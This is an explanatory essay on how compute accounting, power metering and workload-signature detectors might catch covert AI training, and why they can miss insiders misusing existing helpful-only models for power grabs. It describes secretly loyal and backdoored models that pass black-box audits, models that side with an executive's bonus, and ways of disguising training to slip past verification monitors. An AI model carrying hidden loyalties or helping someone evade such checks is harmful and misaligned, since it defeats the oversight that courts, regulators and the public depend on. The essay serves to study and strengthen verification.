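# Why compute-based detection can miss covert misuse of existing frontier AI models

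## Insiders, unreleased models and the idea of watching compute

Compute accounting is a proposed way of checking what an AI developer does with its chips. A verifier, such as an auditor or a government body, works out how much computing the chips could have done over some period and compares that with the computing the developer declares and can show to be genuine. Any computing the declarations don't cover is the unexplained remainder, and a large remainder is a warning. Researchers have developed the idea mainly for agreements that limit AI development, where the fear is secret training of a powerful model. A separate fear is that people inside an AI company could use its models to gain political power, and it is unclear whether compute accounting would detect this.

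An executive could secretly use his company's chips to train a large new model that serves him and not the company. Another executive could do without training and use a model the company already has, in a version without the safeguards that customers meet. Over several months, he could have it plan a campaign to put him beyond the reach of regulators and courts, including which officials to win over, what to tell different groups of voters, and which legal limits might yield to pressure. He could then have it write the campaign material.

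Compute accounting is good at detecting a secret training run, because a run of that size leaves a large amount of compute unaccounted for. It may miss a covert campaign that uses an existing model, because the campaign may need too little compute to stand out from the company's ordinary work. How likely it is to miss one depends largely on how much compute the campaign uses compared with that ordinary work. Some ways of making a model disloyal also need little compute, so accounting could miss them, while some ways of using a model to gain power need a great deal and could be detected.

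### Training, inference and the size of a workload

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training is the computation that sets or later changes those numbers. In its basic form, the developer runs text through the model, measures how badly it predicted what came next, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. In both cases, the model processes text as tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word, and does the same kind of arithmetic whether the tokens belong to a recipe or a plan for a coup.

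Workloads are usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. As a rule of thumb, inference takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for every token the model reads or writes, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, including the same 2 to run the text through the model and roughly 4 more to work out how each weight should change. Active parameters are those used for a given token, which in many large models are only part of the total. Both figures leave out some work, notably relating the tokens of a very long text to one another, so they are suitable only for order-of-magnitude estimates.

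Converting FLOP into chip-hours requires the chip's theoretical top speed and its utilisation, the fraction of that speed the workload achieves. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, and inference usually achieves lower utilisation than training. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, whatever its utilisation.

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation, that is about 4.2 million chip-hours, or ten thousand chips running for seventeen days. Using the finished model to read and write a million tokens, about the length of seven or eight novels, requires 2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁶ = 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Even at a poor 10% utilisation, that takes a little over half a chip-hour.

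Dividing the training rule by the inference rule shows that, for a model of any size, inference matches the training run in FLOP only once the model has handled three tokens for every token of its training text. For the invented model, that means 30 trillion tokens. A company with hundreds of millions of users can reach that total, but one person planning a campaign will not, at least if they work by asking questions and reading the answers.

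### The threat as Forethought describes it

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the danger from insiders in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. They consider systems that surpass top human experts in the skills useful for seizing power, and so are far more capable than any that existed at the time. They write that exclusive access, singular loyalties and secret loyalties would make a coup easier.

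Exclusive access gives a few people far better capabilities than everyone else in strategic planning, persuasion, cyber offence and weapons design. The danger comes from this gap, because sides with the same AI adviser could keep one another in check. Someone who alone had a superhuman adviser might use it to win elections by large margins, choose alliances, spread targeted disinformation and find weak points in constitutional safeguards. A covert campaign of this kind would not require a new model.

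Singular loyalty is more open. As AI systems take over the work of staff, officials or soldiers, their makers could build them to obey one leader. Leaders have always needed the cooperation of other people, some of whom refuse, and obedient machines would remove that check. Something similar but milder already occurs without anyone building it in. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) gave models a role reporting to a chief executive and found them significantly more likely to recommend cutting investment when the executive's bonus depended on raising current earnings. Nobody had told the models to favour the bonus, and the effect vanished when the cut had no bearing on the bonus target. Biased investment advice is very different from help with a coup, but the experiment suggests that an insider may get some partiality from an existing model just by being its boss, with no training run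 for a verifier to find.

A secret loyalty makes a model covertly advance the interests of a particular person or group while it appears to work normally. Forethought fears that an executive could plant one in a company's internal systems, which would then pass it on to later generations until secretly loyal AI was running in government or the military. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports the first test models built to have a limited form of such a loyalty. It reports that the loyalty evaded black-box audits, which judge a model only by its outputs.

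The contrast between the two executives needs a correction, because making a model disloyal need not take a separate large run. In AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario from 2025 written to make the danger concrete, the chief executive gets his secretly loyal AI through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on relatively little text. The factor of 6 still applies, but to far fewer tokens. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite research at the AI company Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A behaviour that waits for a trigger phrase is much cruder than a loyalty, and Banerjee and Aarne say it is unclear whether tampering with public training data could produce a sophisticated loyalty. But if tampering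 of any kind succeeds, the disloyal model can come out of a run that the company honestly declared, and compute accounting will show no discrepancy. Accounting is therefore effective against secret training only when the training is large.

In episode 46 of AXRP, an interview podcast on AI risk, Davidson gives some reasons to worry less about secret loyalties. A company that planted one in a model could be exposed by its own records of the training data, by employees with good analysis tools, or by someone examining the stored weights years later with a better test. An AI company faces no such obstacle to exclusive access, because it has that by default.

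Davidson called it "a lot less clear" whether a head of state could carry out a coup with exclusive access alone, without loyal systems spread through the government and the military. He thought the obvious use of a superior adviser would be to ask it how to get loyal systems into place. The AI Futures story follows that order, with the executive discussing his plan with an unmonitored model about a month before he orders the retraining. If that is right, the quiet use of an existing model matters largely as a first step, and there is another chance to detect the plot through compute accounting only if some later step uses a lot of compute.

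### What an insider has that a customer lacks

AI companies have their best models before anyone outside can use them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study of internal deployment (a company's own use of its models, often before release or without it), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. They expect that some future systems will never be released, since a company that can automate its own research may gain more by keeping a model than by selling access to it.

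An insider may also get a model without safeguards, often called "helpful-only", which complies with requests that the public version would refuse. Companies keep these models for research and other legitimate reasons, and Forethought reported in 2025 that employees had access to them. If a customer asked a released model for help with voter suppression, it would probably refuse, and the request might set off a monitor. A helpful-only model would comply, and if nobody logs the session, there is no record to review. Stix and colleagues add that internal users may be able to set a model's standing instructions, and so could tell it to always act in their own interest. They describe access ranging from the whole company to selected teams to the chief executive alone, but concede that outsiders know very little about actual practice. Their account dates from April 2025, and some companies may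 have tightened their controls since.

Some insiders also have authority over people and systems. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence any review of it. They can also direct computing to their own projects. Junior researchers have less authority, but they work directly with weights and training data and attract less notice. This is awkward for verifiers because the people best placed to misuse a model very often sign the declarations.

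### Who, for what, and with how much compute

Among other remedies, Forethought recommends that AI developers disclose who is using their systems, for what, and with how much compute. For high-stakes uses such as military work and AI research, developers would publish a redacted version and share the details with many of their own employees and with trusted outsiders, including government officials, expert bodies, and legislators from all major parties. Independent auditors would have enough access to confirm that the information is accurate and the redactions fair.

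The recommendation covers three kinds of information, each from a different source. Access records show who used a model. Determining what they used it for requires examining their requests and outputs and knowing what their job is. Compute accounting provides only the third kind, how much computing they used, which is measured on hardware.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the operator of a data centre has to argue that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. This argument works well when a violation needs a lot of compute, as training a frontier model does, but it has little force when half a chip-hour would be enough, because no developer can account for its compute that precisely. The same study observes that large training runs are hard to tell from other AI work at the chip level, because both consist of basic arithmetic.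 If it is already difficult to tell training from inference this way, it is hopeless to try to tell a campaign plan from a marketing plan.

The executive's covert campaign might run on compute that the company has already accounted for. If the company declares a certain amount of inference as internal use by staff, the executive's sessions fit that description. A verifier who re-ran one of them would confirm that the chips had done the declared work, and would find nothing wrong unless somebody also read the text.

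Forethought also considers misuse on a larger scale than one man with one adviser. In its most extreme scenario, a single person directs millions of superintelligent systems at once. It also warns that sharing access to a model may not help if only a few people control the inference compute needed for its best performance. Someone who needed that much compute would be taking chips away from paying customers or research, and measuring the quantity of compute used could reveal this. Whether such measurement can detect misuse therefore depends largely on how much compute it takes to gain a political advantage worth having.

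### When seeking power becomes illegitimate

A use of AI is illegitimate power-seeking when it helps somebody gain, keep or use power through fraud, coercion, deception or evasion of legal limits, or in a way that escapes the institutions meant to check that power. This definition follows Anthropic's published guidance for its Claude models. Under that guidance, legitimacy depends on whether the process is widely recognised as fair (such as winning an election or building a better product), whether the power stays answerable to courts, elections, a free press or institutional oversight, and whether the action is open or relies on concealment. Examples of illegitimate use include large-scale election disinformation, planning a coup, intimidating officials and putting hidden loyalties into AI systems.

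Those cases are easy, but the tests get harder to apply closer to normal political, economic and social life, where, according to the same guidance, many people seek power and advantage legitimately. Secrecy alone is a poor guide, because honest campaigns also keep their strategy from their opponents. The law helps only so far, since lawmakers may not have foreseen what one person can do with very capable AI. Inside a company, Forethought provides at least one further marker, which is that AI should not help executives undermine the ability of the board or the shareholders to oversee them.

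A single session will often show none of this. Some misuse, as Forethought puts it, is "continuous with perfectly legal activities (like lobbying)", and the pattern may appear only over many sessions, read alongside the user's role and duties. An executive who dislikes a bill on AI might have a model draft letters to legislators, identify which are wavering and write advertisements for their districts. If the company discloses the lobbying and the letters are truthful, this is ordinary politics. If the letters leave out a danger that the company has found in its own models, they fall under another of Anthropic's examples, concealing material information about risks to influence policy. His requests to the model could be identical in both cases, because the evidence of the danger would be in a test report elsewhere in the company.

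## How compute accounting balances a developer's books

Compute accounting comes down to one subtraction:

unexplained remainder = measured compute − compute explained by verified declarations

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart propose that the developer passes if the remainder is too little compute for a violation. The subtraction is easy, but the two numbers that go into it are hard to get because neither can be measured directly.

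A hypothetical developer, whose figures are all illustrative, has 500,000 AI chips, each with a theoretical top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates in its article *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world has the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, so this developer has about one fortieth of the total. In a 30-day month (720 hours), its chips supply 500,000 × 720 = 360 million chip-hours.

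*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for turning chip time into operations:

FLOP performed = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

With every chip active all month at 40% utilisation, the hypothetical developer performs about 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A verifier can establish three of the four terms fairly easily, but utilisation is much harder. It can vary from below 1% to around 90% depending on the workload, hardware and software, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). In the same month, the same chips would perform 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 1% utilisation and 1.2 × 10²⁷ at 90%. A verifier can therefore learn little about how much computing took place from a count of chip-hours.

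### From the chips to the declarations

The verifier starts by counting the chips. Inspectors visit the data centres, check the chips against their unique identifiers, and install cameras so that nobody can add or remove any unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could begin immediately if the inspectors had access. The verifier also needs each chip's true top speed. Baker and colleagues would not rely on the manufacturer's figure alone, because the manufacturer might be colluding with the developer. They suggest comparing the chips with known ones or scanning their physical features.

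Counting only the chips that a developer owns would miss a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some developers mainly rent capacity from other companies. Their accounts have to include these rented chips, so the verifier depends on the cloud companies' allocation logs and billing records. The cloud companies would probably also have to share this information with one another, since a single customer may use several of them.

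The next task is to measure what the chips did. Active chip-hours are fairly simple to measure, and the industry already uses them for billing. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the unit that supplies power to each server, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to protect the meters. A few ordinary meters could cover a whole data centre much more cheaply, but their readings would include network equipment, other processors and perhaps cooling, which the verifier would have to estimate and subtract. Metering each chip avoids this problem but may require altering the servers, and the hypothetical developer would need half a million meters.

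The developer then declares what the chips were doing. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, a full declaration includes model weights, training code, training data, intermediate results, records of use and information about utilisation. Because these are a company's most valuable secrets, the verifier analyses them on a small computing cluster that both sides help to secure, and only a short answer, such as "compliant" or "not compliant", leaves it.

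Current practice falls far short of this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) reports that in 2024 many frontier companies stopped disclosing even their compute for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. It also warns that companies organise their research differently and may put the same activity in different categories, which would make their figures hard to compare. A verifier would need to set the categories before asking for the figures.

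The verifier also needs to check declarations before subtracting them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer who claims to use 80% of its compute for inference and 20% for training, while the entire facility is working on one large training run. The accounts are false, but the remainder is zero because every chip-hour is declared. The verifier can use rules like the 2 and 6 FLOP per parameter per token to calculate how many operations the declared work should have needed, but this doesn't show that the work took place. To check that it did, the verifier re-runs a random sample of the work on trusted chips and compares the results.

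### Which question the accounts can answer

Baker and colleagues divide the whole problem of verification into four claims. If all four are true, the developer cannot have broken the rules on a large scale:

- **1A:** The declarations are accurate, so the chips really did the declared work.
- **1B:** The declared work complies with the rules.
- **2A:** The clusters that the verifier knows about have no large undeclared uses.
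- **2B:** No large hidden clusters exist.

Compute accounting addresses only 2A. It relies on other methods for 1A, because a false declaration makes the remainder look smaller than it is, and for 2B, because a developer with a secret data centre could keep perfect accounts for all its others. It does not help with 1B, because a developer could honestly declare that it had deployed a model without a required approval, and the accounts would still balance.

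The executive's covert campaign with an existing model is probably a 1B problem. If it runs as declared inference on known chips, 1A, 2A and 2B can all be true. Baker and colleagues would check 1B by testing the declared models, data and code for the properties the rules require, which is separate from adding up chip-hours.

They also note that the chance of catching a violator is roughly the chance at the weakest of the four points, since a violator will choose that one. Better meters would do little to catch an executive whose requests nobody examines. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, lists accounting among several additional defences in a system built mainly on network taps.

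How much 2A establishes also depends on what counts as "large". Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as the amount of computing that thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. They chose this threshold partly to avoid intruding on small users and partly because random sampling and approximate measurement may not distinguish a small violation from noise.

### Assuming that the developer is efficient

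Baker and colleagues describe three ways to carry out the subtraction with physical sensors. The simplest compares the active chip-hours with the number that the declared work should have needed:

chip-hours explained = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed utilisation)

Model FLOP are the operations a workload requires, each counted once. The verifier deliberately uses high values for peak speed and utilisation, assuming that the developer did the work efficiently. The declared work then accounts for fewer chip-hours, so a developer can't gain hidden capacity just by being more efficient than the verifier expected.

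Suppose the hypothetical developer declares 5.08 × 10²⁶ model FLOP for the month, the verifier confirms this, and every chip was active throughout. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, one chip-hour provides 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the declared work accounts for 352.8 million chip-hours and leaves 7.2 million, or 2% of the total, unaccounted for. If the verifier assumes 42% instead, the same work accounts for only 336 million chip-hours, and the remainder more than triples to 24 million, or 6.7%, without any change in the data centre.

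An assumption that is too low does more damage. If the verifier assumes 40% and the developer achieves 42%, the declared work takes 336 million chip-hours but the verifier credits it with 352.8 million. The developer could then do up to 16.8 million chip-hours of undeclared work without increasing the remainder.

Efficiency varies so much that two percentage points is a small error in estimating it. Verifiers can look at what similar workloads have achieved on similar clusters, or model the hardware in detail, but Baker and colleagues expect that significant uncertainty may remain. They say that developers commonly reach about 50% efficiency in training. Inference is harder to judge because a company may have good reason to sacrifice some efficiency to give customers quick answers, and assuming high efficiency would make that company look suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest that the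 verifier could help an inefficient developer reach the assumed level, perhaps for payment, since greater efficiency would cut the developer's costs.

### Inferring operations from power

Every operation uses energy, so a verifier can also work backwards from electricity to computing. The estimate multiplies the chips' power draw at each moment by the number of operations they get from each joule, and adds up the results over the period:

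hardware FLOP performed = ∫ power(t) × operations per joule(t) dt

Hardware FLOP are all the operations that the chips perform, including repeats. Repeats are common in training because storing every intermediate result takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. Running the text through the model accounts for 2 of the 6 FLOP in the training rule, so a developer who repeats all of that step performs 8 hardware FLOP for every 6 model FLOP. The meters would then record 8 × 10²⁴ hardware FLOP for a training run that needs 6 × 10²⁴ model FLOP.

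The verifier therefore has to decide how much repetition to allow:

hardware FLOP explained = declared model FLOP × allowed ratio of hardware FLOP to model FLOP

Allowing a ratio of 8/6 to a developer who repeats nothing would leave room for 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of undeclared work. Under the strictest ratio, 1, an honest developer who does repeat that step would have a quarter of its operations unexplained. An agreement could instead require developers to limit repetition, though this would reduce efficiency somewhat. This part of the calculation is easier for inference, which normally involves no such repeats.

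The greater difficulty is the number of operations per joule. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy cost of calculations on Nvidia's A100 chip. The cost ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules per operation (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), depending mostly on the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number and how it arranges them. Within a single common format the cost still varied by a factor of two with the data. The verifier can't raise an alarm as long as honest work could have used as much energy as the meter shows, so any gap between the most that honest work might use and what it really used could hide other work. Kimpson and colleagues express this as an upper limit:

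hidden FLOP ≤ (uncertainty in energy per declared FLOP × declared FLOP + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ energy per hidden FLOP

Overhead here means the power that the chip draws for everything except calculation. There is a second limit as well, because hidden work has to fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free. Taking the smaller of the two limits, in the case that most favours a cheating developer, gives the largest amount of hidden computing that the power readings cannot exclude. Kimpson and colleagues calculate it as a share of the chip's capacity, and it falls as the verifier learns more:

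| What the verifier can rely on (each row adds to those above) | Largest hidden share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Power readings and a confirmed number format for the declared work | 1.16 |
| Re-running the declared work at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work would cost at least as much energy as two AI workloads measured in the study | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, which narrows the overhead | 0.059 |
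| A trusted direct report of the overhead | 0.030 |

The first figure exceeds 1 because capacity is counted in operations in the declared number format, and the chip can perform more operations in the same time in a faster format. Kimpson and colleagues don't show that any real workload could reach that limit. They do show that undeclared work worth 41% of the chip's capacity could pass the energy test, which is already a serious problem for a verifier who has only power readings.

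The lower figures depend on conditions that verifiers can't yet meet. Re-running the work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the developer's chips ran, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no deployable method can establish this independently. If the clock speed is unknown, the limit stays at about 1. They also assume that energy use measured on the verifier's chips matches that of the developer's chips to within a few per cent. Measurements on three other A100s were that close, but the researchers did not test other chip models or different cooling.

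### Matching physical signatures

The third approach avoids estimating utilisation or energy per operation. Each workload leaves a pattern in a chip's power draw or data traffic, and the verifier counts the chip-hours whose pattern matches declared work:

chip-hours explained = chip-hours whose measurements match a verified workload

Scher and Thiergart describe how an inspector might obtain the patterns. The inspector temporarily gets access to the code, confirms that the chips are running an approved workload, and records their activity. After that, the inspector needs only the measurements, and asks to see the code again if the measurements change.

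Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the idea on a single Nvidia H200 chip running a small model of 168 million parameters. A probe on the power supply recorded 23.4 hours of electric current. A detector that had learned only from recordings of permitted activity (idling, reading prompts and generating text) flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 test episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

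It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity, but the chip was idle for almost all of that time. The test included less than half an hour of permitted inference, which is too little to rule out several false alarms an hour. That rate would be unmanageable for a developer with hundreds of thousands of chips.

The method also depends heavily on the recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, which a verifier would at least notice. But if the operator runs training while the verifier is making the recordings, the monitor can later miss hidden training. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor with work it should flag. Signatures also shift from day to day. In a rougher check, a detector that had learned from about four minutes of inference flagged 29% of the same kind of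 inference on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the session it learned from.

A real developer runs many models under changing loads, and the verifier would have to record every declared workload. Kimpson did not test how the recording effort grows with the length of the declaration, or whether one probe can monitor several chips. An alarm shows only that a chip did something unlike its declared work, which could be an honest error. A match doesn't reveal the purpose of the work either.

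### How large a remainder to expect

If the verifier can explain 98% of the hypothetical developer's chip-hours for the month, the remaining 2% is 7.2 million chip-hours, equal to 10,000 chips running all month. The 2% is an assumption chosen to illustrate the arithmetic, and the published evidence suggests it is generous.

This figure is tighter than any of Kimpson and colleagues' limits, including the limit of 0.030, which requires every restriction in their study and a direct report of the overhead. The two figures also have different units, which widens the gap. The limits are shares of the operations a chip could perform at its theoretical top speed. Hidden work at 40% utilisation would need 7.5% of the chip-hours to perform 3% of those operations, or 27 million chip-hours for the hypothetical developer. The comparison is rough because the measurements come from single A100s and the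 researchers leave open how to extend their limits to a whole facility.

Regulators currently ask for much less precision. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for AI developers accept estimates of training compute within a 30% margin of error, according to the trade news site PPC Land. That margin applies to a developer's estimate for its own model, not to measurements an inspector could make with sensors. But a verifier who had to build accounts from such loose declarations could not expect a remainder as small as 2%.

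The percentage error doesn't necessarily shrink as a company grows. Random errors on individual chips tend to cancel out across half a million chips, but a wrong assumption about utilisation skews the estimate for every chip in the same direction. Combining methods should help more than size does. For example, Baker and colleagues suggest that if a developer found a way to exceed the assumed utilisation, the software change might also change the physical signature. Nobody has yet shown how far such combinations would reduce the error in a working data centre.

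Even a remainder of 2% in one month could contain the training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP described earlier, which takes about 4.2 million chip-hours. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size above which a US executive order once required developers to report their models, would take about 69 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, nearly ten times the month's remainder. But over ten months, remainders of 2% would add up to 72 million chip-hours, so a verifier who judged each month separately could miss a slow run of that size.

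Using ten thousand chips month after month would also count as large-scale use under Baker and colleagues' definition, so a 2% remainder may be too large to prove 2A for a developer of this size. They mention that an agreement might set its threshold far higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips, because frontier development was already close to that scale in early 2025. A 2% remainder would then be acceptable, but the agreement would have to tolerate hidden projects that use tens of thousands of chips. They also acknowledge that small deployments could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error.

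Idle chips that the verifier counts as active and failed training runs that nobody declared can also add to the remainder without any wrongdoing. Baker and colleagues would therefore have the verifier respond to an ambiguous result in stages. It would first ask for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts like those in arms control. If the answer is unsatisfactory, it could check more of the suspicious facility's work, and later demand more intrusive access, up to having people read the developer's code. In an extreme case, it could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation, at a high economic cost.

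## Why a large covert training run is hard to hide

Suppose the hypothetical developer secretly trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the old US reporting threshold. At 40% utilisation, the run takes:

5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 34.7 million chip-hours

The training run would use 9.6% of the developer's monthly total, almost five times the illustrative remainder of 2%. Finishing it within the month would occupy about 48,000 chips. If the developer leaves the run out of its declarations, the verifier can't attribute a gap that large to measurement error. If the developer declares other work in its place, that work has to pass the verifier's spot checks.

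### What going slowly achieves

A slower run is harder to notice. On 10,000 chips, it takes 145 days and never uses more than 2% of a month's total compute. But if failed runs and measurement errors already leave 2% of compute unaccounted for, the hidden run raises that share to about 4% for nearly five months. It would go unnoticed only if the developer's honest accounts left much less compute unexplained than the verifier assumed.

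Adding up the remainders over several months makes a hidden run easier to detect if the errors are random. Suppose that without a hidden run, the remainder varies by about one percentage point from month to month. A run that adds about two points a month could be mistaken for random error in any single month. Over five months it adds 9.6 points, while the random error grows only to about 2.2 points (√5 times the monthly error), so the verifier can be fairly sure that something is wrong. The error from a wrong assumption about utilisation would not average out, so a verifier that made this mistake could miss the run however long it watched.

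Delay also has a price for the developer. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, put the typical length of a frontier training run at about 100 days and assume that a developer will wait 18 months at most. They would call a safeguard effective if it stretched the run to three years or more, because the rest of the field would have moved on by then. For the hypothetical developer, a constant 2% remainder could contain runs of these sizes:

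| Length of the run | Largest run that fits in a 2% remainder |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 100 days | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 18 months | 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 3 years | 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is too big to finish in the usual 100 days but fits easily into 18 months. Accounting alone therefore limits the size of secret runs, and the limit rises with the number of chips the developer has.

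A developer could also split a run across several cloud companies. Seferis and Fist think a verifier could probably detect this, because they expect fewer than ten companies to be able to host frontier training, and those companies already record their customers and each job's hardware and network traffic. The companies would have to share these records with one another or with a regulator, across national borders, which Seferis and Fist regard as mainly a political problem.

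### The rhythm of synchronised chips

The verifier can also look for training directly. Kimpson and colleagues found that total energy use puts only a loose limit on hidden computing, but second-to-second changes in a data centre's power draw reveal more.

In large-scale training, thousands of chips synchronize their work. Each processes its share of the text, and the chips then combine their results before any of them can start the next batch. The chips draw about 30% less power while communicating than while computing, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls with it. Inference has no such shared cycle, because requests arrive at random and the servers add new ones and drop finished ones at every step.

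Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector for the pulse. The difficulty is that the beat drifts, since one overheating chip or congested cable slows all the others. A test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of simulated runs with a steady beat, but only 23% when the beat wandered by about 0.4 cycles per second. Their detector instead cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames, measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame, and looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

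score = (contrast added up along the path − penalty × total change in frequency) ÷ number of frames

Training produces a regular rhythm whose frequency can drift. A detector that traces a smooth path through the frequencies over time can follow this drift, so training still scores high. The random fluctuations of inference rarely form a smooth path, so they rarely score as high.

The researchers tested the detector on simulated data centres in which one main workload, either inference or training, took 90% of the AI power and small training and fine-tuning jobs took the rest. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of the recordings where the main workload was inference, the detector caught at least 96% of the main training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, averaging each over half a second or less.

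At a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest operator's data centre would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute recordings. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined each day's scores into one test, which raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

They then tried eight ways of disguising the beat, and most hid very little. The strongest hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but the day-long test still caught 87% of the runs. Nearly all the runs it missed would have escaped however long the test continued.

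Disguise also made the training less efficient. In experiments with a model of only 30 million parameters, the strongest disguise needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. Another needed 267% more, and the day-long test detected, within six hours, every run that used it.

These penalties make the run easier to find in the accounts. With 93% more compute, the run grows from 34.7 million chip-hours to 67 million, and the developer would need more than nine months of 2% remainders to fit it in. With 267% more, it grows to 127 million and needs almost eighteen months. So the two methods work better together than alone if the penalties also apply to frontier models, which the researchers leave as an open question.

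The study's main weakness is that all its power recordings are synthetic, because measurements of whole data centres are proprietary. The simulated training is based on published measurements, but the researchers had to devise their own inference model and have not checked it against a real facility.

The detector also responds to any strong, regular fluctuation in power draw, whatever the cause. Servers processing large batches of documents could produce one during permitted inference, and the chips' own power controls could too. Equipment that smooths power draw to help the electricity grid could also weaken a real training signal, so the verifier would want another meter between that equipment and the chips.

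In the simulations, the training run always used at least a fifth of the AI power measured by the meter. A run on 48,000 chips would probably use most of the AI power in any building that housed it. A run on 10,000 chips in a hall of 100,000 would use about a tenth, which is below the simulated range. Separate meters for smaller groups of chips should make a run like that easier to detect.

### Measurements on real chips

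Two other studies used real hardware. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. They recorded seventeen open AI models and 25 non-AI workloads for five seconds at a time. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in current when the chip updated the model's weights, a step that Gargiulo and Kulp expect to be limited by how fast the chip can move data.

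Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at telling whether a chip was being used for training.

Disguise lowers detection in both studies. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, each with a classifier trained only on the other three. The classifier caught three disguises at least 99% of the time, but caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for the weight update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%.

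Rahman and Tajdari report an average of 95.2% on unfamiliar disguises, or 92.2% if they include disguises devised with knowledge of how the classifier works. Detection of the hardest disguises ranged from 43% to 87%. Gargiulo and Kulp cite 98.2% as the average for unfamiliar disguises, but in Rahman and Tajdari's paper that figure is the accuracy over the whole collection.

Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several chips at once, partly because the chips have to exchange data and this traffic is an additional clue. The result is encouraging for verifiers because the run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP needs thousands of chips. However, the largest machines in the study had only eight. The four methods of disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp tested also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so the same run would take between 1.4 and 3.3 times as many chip-hours.

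Neither method is ready for a developer with half a million chips. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the recordings that contained no training. At that rate, it would wrongly flag around 15,000 chips at any moment, more than the 10,000 that make up the 2% remainder. The readings also pass through software that the developer controls, so the verifier would need tamper-resistant hardware to trust them. The current probe avoids that problem but requires physical access to each chip, and probably continuous monitoring on site.

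### Declared inference as the normal case

All these tests are designed to detect training, and they treat inference as harmless. Rahman and Tajdari reduce the problem to whether a chip is being used for training. Kimpson and colleagues set their alarm threshold from recordings of inference. Misuse of a model through declared inference therefore falls within what the tests define as normal.

The effect on the evidence is easy to calculate:

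odds after an alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm if guilty ÷ chance of an alarm if innocent)

The detector for whole data centres raises an alarm for at least 96% of undisguised training and 1% of inference. If the verifier thought beforehand that there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of secret training, one alarm would raise it to about 1 in 11. A covert planning session on the declared model has the same 1% chance of raising an alarm as any other inference. An alarm therefore wouldn't change the verifier's estimate of whether such a session had taken place, even if the detector were better at detecting training.

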